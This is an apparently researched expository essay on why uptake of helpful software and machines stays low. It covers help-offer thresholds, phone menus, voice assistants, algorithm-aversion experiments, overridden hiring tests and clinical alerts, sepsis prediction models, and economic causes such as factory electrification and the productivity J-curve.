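In an invented example, wanted help gains 4 points and an unwanted interruption loses 6, so the program should offer help only when the probability that the user wants it is above 6/10, or 60 per cent. In the earlier example, a pause alone gave a probability of 24 per cent, so the program should not offer help. A pause and a menu search together gave 76 per cent, so it should. For an expert who would gain only 1 point from the help, the threshold rises to 6/7, or about 86 per cent, and 76 per cent is no longer enough, which is why the program should notice when a user's skill grows.

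How a program offers help matters as much as how well it guesses that help is needed. An unwanted offer might lose the user only 1 point if it appears in a small window that disappears by itself. For the beginner, the threshold then falls to 1/5, or 20 per cent, and the pause alone would justify an offer. A program that understands its users badly can still be welcome if its mistakes do little harm. The formula's weakness is that someone has to supply B and C, which vary between people and from moment to moment. Lumière's slider dealt with this by letting the user set the threshold.

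### Telephone menus and the zero key

Telephone menus ask callers to press a number for each kind of enquiry. Many callers learnt to press zero, often repeatedly, hoping to reach a person. In 2005 the American software entrepreneur Paul English published a list of the key presses that reached a human at different companies. The list grew into the website GetHuman. This workaround shows that some callers wanted a person badly enough to look up a code, but not what share of callers did.

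Callers had trouble with the older keypad menus before they pressed a key. They had to listen to options that did not concern them and fit their problem into the company's categories. Someone whose bill was wrong because of a faulty repair might not know whether to choose billing or repairs. A switchboard operator would have let the caller explain, asked a question if necessary, and passed on what the caller had said. Weak language understanding cannot explain this trouble, because the machine only had to register which key the caller pressed. Speech-driven menus later added recognition errors to these problems.

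Companies can miss such a failure if they judge a menu by containment, the share of calls that never reach an employee. Suppose that of 1,000 callers, 550 get what they want from the menu, 300 reach an employee and 150 hang up in frustration. Containment is 70 per cent, but the menu serves only 55 per cent of callers. Removing the option to press zero would probably raise containment and might lower the share of callers served.

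Keypad menus fit the hidden-requirement explanation better than any other system in this section, but the explanation does not account for every caller who pressed zero. Some probably had simple requests that the menu would have handled as quickly as an operator. Companies also had a strong reason to keep unpopular menus, because the menus saved wages.

### Facebook M and the shop bots

Facebook launched M, an assistant inside its Messenger app, in August 2015. Users could text it to ask for almost anything, such as a restaurant booking or a gift. *Like Having a Really bad PA* (Luger and Sellen, 2016) describes M as a hybrid of artificial intelligence and human responses. Employees checked the software's replies and did the work it could not do. Press reports put the number of users at about 2,000, mostly in California. Facebook closed the service in January 2018.

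M's users effectively had a human helper, so poor understanding and bad manners probably put few of them off. According to Wired's report of the closure, people whose first requests succeeded went on to ask for harder things. This was the opposite of low uptake, and it made the service harder to automate. Wired also quoted an estimate from someone familiar with the project that the software never handled more than 30 per cent of the work alone. The company abandoned M because it could not replace the employees at an acceptable cost, which makes M a case of weak capability and high expense. The users' enthusiasm is also weaker evidence of demand than it seems, because they were getting the labour free.

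In April 2016 Facebook opened Messenger to bots made by other businesses, so customers could order goods or get news by chatting. Microsoft was promoting bots at the same time, and Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft's announcement immediately reminded people of Clippy. Many later articles say that Messenger's bots failed 70 per cent of the time. The figure comes from a February 2017 report by The Information, a technology news site, and spread mainly through a summary in The Register. According to that summary, the software could meet only about 30 per cent of requests without a person stepping in.

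The figure measures how much work the software did alone. A customer whose request went to an employee may still have been satisfied. The figure is also so close to Wired's estimate for M that the two may describe the same system, in which case it is weak evidence that the bots run by florists and clothes shops failed. Facebook does not appear to have published data that would settle the matter.

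There is therefore no reliable failure rate for the shop bots, but their slowness is a plausible reason for low use. Luger and Sellen cite earlier researchers who argued that conversation is most valuable for complex tasks, such as requests that take several turns to express. Buying a bunch of flowers is simple, and a customer can tap a photograph faster than they can describe what they want. Even a well-mannered bot that understood every word would have been slower than the shop's website, and so would have failed Horvitz's first principle.

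### What voice assistants seemed to promise

Apple released the voice assistant Siri in 2011, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon soon followed with their own. Between November 2014 and February 2015, Luger and Sellen interviewed 14 people who considered themselves regular users of such an assistant, ten of whom used Siri. The participants mostly asked for the weather or set reminders, usually when their hands were busy, and only one preferred the assistant to other ways of getting things done.

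Much of the trouble was that the assistants failed to understand what people said. Four of the five women said the software could not reliably recognise their voices, and the reason people gave most often for using it less was that it misunderstood words. The assistants also failed to connect a question to the one before it. When one user asked about today's weather and then about tomorrow's, the assistant offered to search the web for the second question. People responded by dropping words and speaking slowly, and they generally gave up on a task after two to six failures. One man stopped trying to book cinema tickets and went back to tasks he knew would work.

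Perfect speech recognition would not have shown people what their assistant could do, and half the interviewees said they did not know. Some felt overwhelmed by the possibilities, and others assumed it could do very little. A new human assistant would explain early on which jobs they could and could not do. The software gave few such hints, and its scripted jokes were probably misleading. Nearly everyone had started by playing with it, and some then expected it to handle real tasks as smoothly as it had handled the jokes. People with less technical knowledge began with higher expectations and were more likely to blame themselves when a request failed.

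Weak understanding and unclear limits both played a part, and the interviews suggest that weak understanding came first. Clearer limits would have spared people some wasted attempts, but the assistant would still have misheard them. The sample can't show why most people stayed away, since it included only regular users, who may have been unusually patient.

*What can I help you with?* (Cowan, Pantidi and colleagues, 2017) cites a survey in which 98 per cent of iPhone owners had tried Siri but only 30 per cent used it regularly. Nearly all the owners who did not use Siri regularly had therefore tried it at least once. Cowan and colleagues gave 20 people at a university, most of them infrequent users, six tasks to do with Siri, such as sending a text and finding a recipe, and talked to them in groups the next day.

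Most of the participants thought Siri's speech recognition had improved a great deal since its release, yet 11 of the 20 were not active users. This suggests that better recognition had not been enough to make them regular users, though the evidence is weak because it relies on their memories and they still reported mistakes with accents and background noise. Several had wanted to use Siri while driving, but it told them to unlock the phone or choose a name from a list on the screen. One participant, told to tap on the right John, reasoned that they might as well type the message. Siri had interpreted the request correctly but still required the driver to look at and touch the phone, which anyone helping a driver would have known to avoid.

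Other objections fit neither cause. Participants disliked Siri's reliance on Apple's own apps, and some had switched features off because they believed Apple was keeping recordings of them. Many were too embarrassed to talk to Siri on a bus, and greater accuracy or tact would not have changed that. They did not mind others overhearing their phone calls, but talking to a machine felt like talking to a wall, and several thought people in their country would find it ridiculous.

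## The view that people reject machines that would serve them well

Users are the best judges of whether they feel foolish talking to a phone on a bus, but an outsider can check a forecast or diagnosis against what happened. Some psychologists who have made such comparisons conclude that people often turn down machines that would give them better results. They call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer human judgement to an algorithm that performs as well or better. If they are right, low uptake would show that users judged badly, and the specification might be complete.

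The argument starts from a long series of studies comparing people's forecasts with those of formulas. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies, on subjects such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the formulas beat the human judges. A later analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour put the formulas' average advantage at 10 per cent. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) cite this record in *Algorithm Aversion* and ask why people so often ignore the better forecaster available to them. They use "algorithm" to mean any fixed rule for turning evidence into a forecast, even a simple weighted sum.

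### Watching a model make mistakes

People who hold this view say that users reject helpful machines because they lose faith in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Most drivers forgive themselves for choosing a slow route, but many would stop trusting a satnav that chose it.

In the first of five experiments, 361 people played a business school's admissions officer. They read the application data of real former students and predicted how each had ranked against classmates on a mix of grades, reputation and later career success. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off they were, another saw the model's forecasts and errors, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

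The model's forecasts were off by 22 percentiles on average, and the participants' own by 27. Even so, people who had seen the model's errors were much less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Seeing their own larger errors did not clearly make participants less likely to bet on their own forecasts.

Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both the model and a person make forecasts. The model did better in 83 per cent of these cases, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. The effect was weaker but still present when people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, a task on which participants' errors were about twice as large as the model's. It also held when people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

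The loss of confidence was partly sensible. In one experiment, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly, but it placed six. Those who had watched it work expected about 15, which was still too high. People went wrong when they compared the model with themselves. Those without practice expected to place about 17 states exactly, but participants placed two.

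The stakes were low, too. Betting on the model in the first experiment would have earned a participant $1.78 on average instead of $1.38, and someone who enjoyed making the forecasts might reasonably give up 40 cents to do so. The participants also had no information that the model lacked, which made the comparison fair but removed the best reason a doctor or a manager has for overruling a machine.

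The experiments weaken a test that seemed promising for the Bankograph, whether use rose as customers got to know the machine. People used a good model less after getting to know it, and they would presumably have done the same with a bad one. A fall in use over time could therefore reflect either a task requirement the machine doesn't meet or an unfair reaction to a few visible errors.

### What a little control changes

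Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would be more willing to use a model if they could adjust its forecasts. They asked 288 people to predict teenagers' percentile scores on a maths test and told them that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. The model was chosen by 32 per cent of people who had to use its forecasts unchanged, and by 76 per cent of those who could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles.

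A further experiment with 816 people varied the size of the permitted adjustment.

| Largest change allowed to each forecast | Share choosing the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 percentiles |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 percentiles |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 percentiles |

Moving a forecast by two percentiles can reduce its error by at most two, a small gain when the average error is 17.5. People are unlikely to have wanted the adjustment for accuracy, yet allowing it raised use by 21 points. This is the clearest evidence that people may refuse a machine for reasons unrelated to how well it does the job. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists a desire for agency first among the causes.

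A designer could reply that adjustment is a function like any other, and that the unadjustable version lacked it. Adjustment would then be a hidden requirement on the definition used here. It is a borderline case, like the receipt from a deposit machine, because the two explanations overlap. Both lead to the same practical advice.

More use did not always bring better results. In an experiment with the airline rankings, some people could overrule the model as much as they liked on ten of their 20 forecasts. In this group, 77 per cent chose to use the model, compared with 47 per cent of those who had to accept it unchanged, but the two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate. Some people who chose the model changed its forecasts so much that they lost its advantage.

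### When people prefer the algorithm

Other experiments have found the opposite preference. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included judging a stranger's weight from a photograph and predicting the popularity of songs.

Experiments of this kind measure how far advice moves someone. A participant makes an estimate, sees the advice and gives a final answer, and the weight of the advice is:

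(final answer − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses 60 kilograms, reads advice of 80 and settles on 70. They moved 10 of the 20 kilograms toward the advice, so its weight is 0.5. Ignoring the advice would give a weight of 0, and adopting it completely would give 1. If the same advice gets a higher weight when it is labelled "algorithm" than when it is labelled "person", the difference comes from the label.

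The two sets of findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail before they received its advice, and people in Dietvorst's experiments who had not seen the model at work were also more confident in it than in the human forecaster. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'*, the researchers said that people are willing enough to choose an algorithm until they see its mistakes in practice. In Logg's experiments, the preference for the algorithm also weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate instead of another adviser's.

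Whether people accept a machine's advice also depends on the subject and on the person. Logg and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on friends than on software to recommend books, films and jokes, and in which people imagining themselves as patients were more likely to follow advice to have an operation if it came from a doctor rather than a computer. According to the literature review in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), older people and women tend to be more averse to algorithms, better-educated people are more accepting, and experts are often more averse than lay people.

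People therefore have no general dislike of algorithms that could explain low uptake wherever it occurs. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that people over-react to errors they see a machine make, especially when the alternative is their own judgement. Usage logs could test this. If people are over-reacting to errors, use should drop soon after a user sees the system get something wrong, even if its overall record is good. If the system instead fails to meet a requirement of the task, use should stay low in the situations where that requirement applies, as with the English muscle and joint tool and patients who had pain in several places.

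### Experts with a reputation to protect

A version of the argument adds a motive for professionals. Doctors earn their standing by exercising judgement, so software that makes the judgements for them threatens their independence and status. On this account, a doctor may refuse good advice because accepting it would make the doctor seem replaceable.

Several findings fit this view. Logg and colleagues found that professional forecasters gave an algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which people who knew more about a subject relied less on a formula and did worse. They also noticed that participants were more willing to bet on the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own, and suggested that aversion may be strongest in people whose forecasts the algorithm would replace. This evidence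 is only suggestive because the comparison is between separate experiments.

Professionals may also have good reason to worry about appearances. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research showing that people judge professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a human. If patients think less of a doctor who consults a computer, a doctor who avoids it for that reason has judged them correctly, regardless of how good the advice is. Comparisons of accuracy leave out this effect on patients' opinions.

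The medical evidence described earlier gives this explanation limited support. In the review of 67 papers on hospital systems, poor fit with existing work was a far more common barrier than distrust, and English clinicians who opened the muscle and joint tool seldom rejected its advice. But few people will tell a researcher that they ignored good advice to protect their status, so questionnaires probably understate this motive.

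The advice doctors refuse is better evidence of their motives than what they say. Doctors who know something extra about the patient should refuse bad advice more often than good, while doctors who are protecting their professional role have no reason to single out the bad advice.

### How a worse judge can improve on a better machine

People can be right to decline a machine's advice even if the machine is more accurate than they are overall, as long as they are more accurate on the cases where they decline it.

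Suppose, with invented figures, that a program is right in 80 cases out of 100 and a clinician working alone is right in 70. The clinician overrules the program in 20 cases and follows it in the rest. If the program would have been right in only 8 of those 20 and the clinician is right in 12, the pair get 84 cases right, four more than the program alone. If the program would have been right in 16 of the 20 and the clinician is right in 14, the pair get 78, two fewer than the program alone. The clinician's overall skill and number of overrides are the same in both versions, so the difference comes from which cases the clinician overruled.

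Neither the override rate nor the program's average accuracy shows that difference, so a few researchers have checked what happened when people declined the advice.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruit for similar simple service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. Half of the workers who left these jobs did so within 99 days. The firms introduced an online test that graded applicants green, yellow or red, based on the answers that had best predicted earlier workers' success. Managers saw the grades but could hire whomever they liked. The test reached different sites at different times, so the researchers could separate its effect from general trends. They found that it lengthened the average stay by about 25 per cent.

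Managers often went against the grades. The researchers counted one exception for each pairing of a hired applicant with an unhired applicant in the same pool who had a better grade, then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs. A manager who hires one of each leaves two greens unhired, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so the manager's exception rate is 33 per cent. The average in the real data was 22 per cent.

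If managers overruled the test only when they knew something useful about an applicant, those who did so most should have hired at least as well as the rest, but they hired worse. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) above average hired people who stayed about 6 per cent less time. The test also helped less at sites that overruled it more often. It lengthened stays by an estimated 26 per cent at a site with an average exception rate, but by only 9 per cent at a site one standard deviation higher.

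The sharpest comparison used applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a red applicant stayed about 14 per cent longer than the red, and yellows about 12 per cent longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed only 4 per cent longer, which could be chance. The managers were not trading length of stay for productivity either. At the firms that recorded output per hour, people hired by managers who made more exceptions did not produce more.

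This is strong evidence for the view, because it comes from real decisions by managers who had met or read about the applicants and so had information the test lacked. On balance, that information did not help them. But the researchers could not see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had refused the job would seem to have ignored the test. The main result held when the researchers looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely.

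Hoffman and colleagues also use "bias" for any preference that the firm does not share. Managers who hired people with interests similar to their own may have understood the test and wanted something else from the hire, so not every exception that hurt the firm came from misjudging the machine. The setting also favoured the test because the jobs were simple and solitary. The managers rarely worked with the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

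### Doctors beside a chatbot, and doctors beside a warning

Some studies of clinicians point the same way. In a 2024 trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Half could use the chatbot GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and half had only the references. Their median scores were 76 and 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, yet the doctors who could use it gained almost nothing.

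Far stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, but the trial does show that doctors can have a good adviser without benefiting from it. It does not show that they rejected its advice. Some may have asked it narrow questions, while the researchers gave it the whole case with a carefully written prompt. Someone had also collected and written up the facts beforehand, as in the 1979 test of MYCIN, and a chatbot on a ward would depend on a busy person to do that.

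Doctors' refusals look more justified when they are overriding drug-safety warnings. In a 2014 study of outpatient prescribing by Karen Nanji and colleagues, doctors had overridden about half of more than 150,000 warnings, and reviewers judged 53 per cent of the overrides appropriate. In a later study of hospital inpatients by the same group, about 60 per cent were judged appropriate.

The average obscures large differences between types of warning. In the 2014 study, reviewers approved 92 per cent of overrides of allergy warnings but only 12 per cent of overrides of advice about patients with poor kidney function. Doctors were mostly right to dismiss the allergy warnings, which a better specification would have suppressed, but they mostly needed the kidney advice they ignored. The kidney finding supports the view that people reject useful machines, although alert fatigue from the pointless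 warnings may have caused some of those overrides.

### Call screeners who noticed faulty scores

The best evidence that people can be right to reject a machine's advice comes from an accident. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and its staff decide which calls need an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that searched public records and displayed a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would later remove a child from home or receive another report. If the removal score was 18 or more, the tool labelled an investigation mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

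For more than a year a technical fault fed some wrong data into the tool, so some families received scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later calculated the correct scores and compared both sets of scores with what the staff had done.

Staff took some account of the tool but did not always follow it. The overall share of calls they investigated stayed at about 45 per cent, but among calls that deserved the mandatory label, the share rose from 58 to 71 per cent after the tool arrived. They investigated only 66 per cent of the calls that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57 per cent of those that carried the label by mistake.

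Staff were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls that displayed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. When social workers then visited the families, they opened a case for more than half of those whose true score was higher and 15 per cent of the others. The social workers' decisions support the staff's choices with evidence beyond the tool's corrected score, which might also be wrong.

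The gap between 66 and 57 per cent is modest, and staff still investigated most of the families that the tool had flagged in error. For scores that were too high, De-Arteaga and colleagues saw a clear correction only at the top of the scale. They could not ethically run an experiment that displayed false scores on purpose, so other differences between the calls may have contributed.

The staff could do this because they had heard the call and could open the family's records, which still held the correct data. They had also learnt the job before the tool existed. Dietvorst's participants had no such second source of information. The hiring managers had interviews and CVs, but these did not help them, so extra information is not enough on its own. The screeners' records contained the facts that the tool had got wrong, whereas a manager's impression from an interview may be a poor guide to how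 long someone will stay.

De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff hired after the tool arrived would do as well. If not, the county's overrides could become rarer over the years while its staff got worse at catching mistakes, and a chart of uptake would show only improvement.

### A sepsis alarm that hospitals installed and rarely checked

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that assigned patients a sepsis risk score, which hospitals could use to alert staff. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, more than half of American hospitals use Epic's tool.

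In 2021 researchers at the university published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7 per cent of which involved sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63 per cent chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model would give 1.

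According to NHLBI, the American government's heart, lung and blood institute, the model alerted staff in 18 per cent of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67 per cent. It therefore caught 843 cases with about 6,900 alerts, so roughly seven alerts in eight were false. These figures overstate the model's usefulness, because an alert helps most when staff have not already noticed the problem. Only 7 per cent of all patients with sepsis were identified by the model and missed by clinicians, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

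Epic had reported much better results. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes. Hospitals assign these codes to get paid, and they are a poor guide to when a patient fell ill. The model also used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert that depends on the order comes too late to help. Both are faults in the task specification, which used a poor measure of success and left out what the staff already know. Researchers found these faults by comparing the scores with patients' records, not through low uptake.

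*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other external tests gave values from 0.47 to 0.83, so the model was worse than chance in one setting and good in another. A hospital could learn how well the model worked for its own patients only by testing it on them.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of the patients it flagged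 had sepsis, about twice the first version's share. Correct alerts typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before a clinician's first order for tests or antibiotics.

The new version is clearly better, though staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours. The figures may be somewhat too favorable, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the researchers' definition of sepsis depended partly on those orders. The researchers think this effect was small, because sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals switched versions.

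By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. Quality cannot explain this split. Wong and colleagues note that guidelines strongly recommend screening hospital patients for sepsis, which gives a hospital reason to have some alarm. They also note that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them locally. The people who choose the alarm seldom respond to it themselves.

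### Use through compulsion and over-reliance

The owner decides whether to install an alarm, and none of these checks counted how often nurses and doctors acted on an alert. Because the alarm runs on every patient without anyone having to open it, a hospital that counted the patients scored would report nearly complete use of a model that missed two cases in three. The staff may have been dismissing most of the alerts, and with the first version they would usually have been right to.

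Staff can be too slow to act on a better alarm. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study of a different sepsis system, TREWS, which covered 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. When staff confirmed its alert within three hours, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment for differences between patients. If the prompt response caused that difference, some patients died because staff responded slowly to a good machine. But response times were not randomised, and staff may have been slowest with patients whose illness was hardest to recognise or treat.

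Good systems can thus go unused while poor ones are widely used, sometimes because their use is compulsory and sometimes because people follow bad advice voluntarily. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine even when available information shows it is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, from errors of commission, in which they act on a mistaken recommendation. Pilots in highly automated cockpits have made errors of omission by relying on the displays instead of looking for information themselves. Earlier research links over-reliance to complex tasks and time pressure, both of which are common on hospital wards.

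For a sepsis alarm, the error of omission is more worrying. A nurse who dismisses a false alert loses a minute, but one who is reassured by the lack of an alert may miss a patient who is deteriorating. The first Epic model missed 1,709 patients with sepsis. An override log would not record the nurse's mistake, because there was no alert to override.

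## The view that cost, incentives and time decide uptake

Three years after Epic released a better sepsis model, more than 100 organisations were still running the first one. Replacing software takes money and staff time, and organisations can easily put it off while the old system still runs. Some economists and historians think much low uptake has similar causes. The designers may have described the task correctly and the users may have judged the machine fairly, but adopting it costs too much, the gains go to someone other than the adopter, or nobody has yet rearranged the work around it. Their best evidence is that some technologies went from almost no use to almost universal use while the task stayed the same. If that is normal, low uptake in the early years is weak evidence about the task.

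### Electric motors in factories built for steam

Before electricity, a single steam engine or water wheel usually powered a whole factory. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine or wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were working, and one broken shaft could stop every machine in a room.

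Manufacturers probably began driving machinery with electric motors in 1883. At first they replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895 one motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms in this way. The mill could now draw its power from a dam upriver, but work on the factory floor went on much as before.

The economic historian Paul David made this a standard case in 1990, when economists were asking why computers had done so little for productivity. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) traces how slowly electric motors spread. At the end of the 1880s they supplied well under 0.5 per cent of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Their share was about 5 per cent in 1899 and 11 per cent in 1904, and it passed half only around 1920.

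The large gains came with unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Without overhead shafts, builders could put up lighter, single-storey factories, and managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one section for changes while the rest kept running. Economists measure such gains by total factor productivity, which compares output with the labour and capital used to produce it. According to David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, it grew in American manufacturing by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups.

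David and Wright blame the delay in electrifying factories largely on old factories that still worked. Suppose, with invented figures, that an existing steam factory makes a part for $10 in running costs, while a new electric factory would make it for $8 plus $3 to pay for the building. Someone starting from scratch should choose electricity, because a new steam factory would also need $3 per part for its building, for a total of $13 rather than $11. But the existing owner has already paid for a building and would spend $1 more per part by switching, so they should wait until the old building wears out or power gets cheaper. Power did get much cheaper after about 1914, when regional utilities' rates fell.

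The motor was only one cause of the gains of the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages had risen by 50 to 70 per cent relative to other prices in a decade, which gave employers a strong reason to use labour better. David and Wright think the motor and higher wages reinforced each other, so it is hard to say how much either would have achieved alone.

### The productivity J-curve

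Complementary investment is the spending on training, equipment and reorganised work that a new technology needs before it pays off. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) explains how this spending can make a good technology look like a bad purchase. Accountants count machines and buildings as assets, but they mostly leave out new procedures, trained staff and customers who have learnt to order online. While a company builds these unrecorded assets, it sells less, so its measured productivity falls. Later it benefits from them, and measured productivity overstates the improvement. A graph of the error in measured productivity over time dips and then climbs in a J shape.

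In an invented example, a retailer's 100 staff sell $10 million of goods a year. For two years it moves ten of them from sales to building an online ordering system and training their colleagues to use it.

| Year | Staff selling | Staff building the system | Sales | Sales per employee | Sales plus the cost of the system built that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | $10.0m | $100,000 | $10.0m |
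| 1 | 90 | 10 | $9.0m | $90,000 | $10.0m |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | $9.0m | $90,000 | $10.0m |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | $11.2m | $112,000 | $11.2m |

In years 1 and 2 the retailer appears 10 per cent less productive, although its staff did as much work as before. In year 3 it appears 12 per cent more productive than at the start, but part of that gain is the return on a $2 million system that is not recorded in its books. If such a system should earn $300,000 a year, the true improvement is 9 per cent.

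The retailer gave up $2 million in sales and now gains $1.2 million a year, so it breaks even 20 months after the system opens. An owner who reviewed the project after the first year would see only a loss and might abandon it. A trial as short as the Bankograph's six months would end during the dip.

In the journal version of their work, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate that American productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9 per cent above the official level if the hidden assets that go with computers and software were counted. They infer the size of these assets from share prices, reasoning that investors pay for know-how that accountants leave out. If investors overvalued technology companies, the estimate is too high.

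McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, used Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021 to look for a fall in productivity within individual factories. Plants that used more AI were less productive at first, with total factor productivity 1.33 per cent lower for each standard deviation increase in an index of AI use. A method that isolates plants on the margin of adopting AI gave a loss of about 44 per cent, which McElheran and colleagues don't consider typical. The plants also held more half-finished stock, bought more robots and shed workers, so the losses did not come only from gaps in the accounts. Early adopters later grew faster on average. But the researchers did not know when each plant had started using AI, and the growth figures cover only surviving plants, which may make the recovery look more reliable than it was.

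### Shared software that gave some people extra work

A J-curve assumes that the people who invest in a change eventually benefit from it. But in *Why CSCW Applications Fail* (1988), Jonathan Grudin argued that software shared by a group, known as computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), often fails because it requires extra work from some people while others get the benefit.

One of Grudin's examples was software that finds a free time for a meeting by searching everyone's electronic calendar. It saves trouble for the person who calls the meeting, but only if everybody else keeps a calendar up to date. In an invented office of ten people, each spends ten minutes a week on the calendar, or 100 minutes in total. The two managers who call meetings each save 90 minutes, or 180 in total. The office gains 80 minutes a week, but the other eight people each spend ten minutes and get nothing in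 return. If those eight stop updating their calendars, the software proposes times when they are busy, and the managers stop using it too.

Grudin also explained why companies kept buying such products. The managers who approved them could easily imagine the benefit to people like themselves and tended to overlook the work they created for others. His argument rests on cases and reasoning, and he did not count how many products failed for this reason. But unlike the other explanations, it shows how a program can do its job, save the organisation time and still leave most of its users worse off.

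Grudin and Leysia Palen found that by the mid-1990s, employees at Microsoft and Sun Microsystems routinely used shared calendars, though managers had not ordered them to. By then nearly everyone in those companies had a networked computer, colleagues expected one another to keep calendars current, and the programs had become easier to use and worked with e-mail. This history fits the view that uptake takes time, except that the software had also improved.

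### Paying hospitals to buy electronic records

The clearest evidence that money changes uptake comes from American hospitals. Under the HITECH Act of 2009, the federal government began paying hospitals in 2011 if they adopted electronic health records and used them in specified ways. It later cut payments to hospitals that did not. Psychiatric, rehabilitation and long-term hospitals mostly did not qualify for the program, which gave researchers a comparison group.

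*HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha, 2017) compares hospitals that qualified for the act's incentive payments with hospitals that didn't. Among those that qualified, the share with electronic records rose by 3.2 percentage points a year from 2008 to 2010 and by 14.2 points a year from 2011 to 2015. Among the others, it rose by 0.1 points a year in the first period and 3.3 points a year in the second. The yearly increase grew by 11 points in the first group and about 3 in the second, so the payments appear to have added roughly 8 points a year.

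The two groups treat different patients, and the gap between them might have widened somewhat without the payments. But a sudden improvement in hospitals' opinion of computers can't easily explain so large a change in so short a time. A researcher surveying hospitals in 2009 could have found that most had no electronic records, and might have concluded that the records did not suit the work, but six years later most of the same hospitals had them.

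The episode is limited as evidence for two reasons. The government paid only for certified systems with a required list of functions, so the payments changed the software as well as increasing sales. Adoption by a hospital is also not the same as uptake by its staff. Once a hospital had bought a system, its doctors had to use it, but they overrode many of its warnings, and some hospitals hired scribes to do the typing. The problem resembles the one Grudin described, since clinicians were entering data that often helped billing departments and regulators more than themselves.

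### How cash machines spread after 1967

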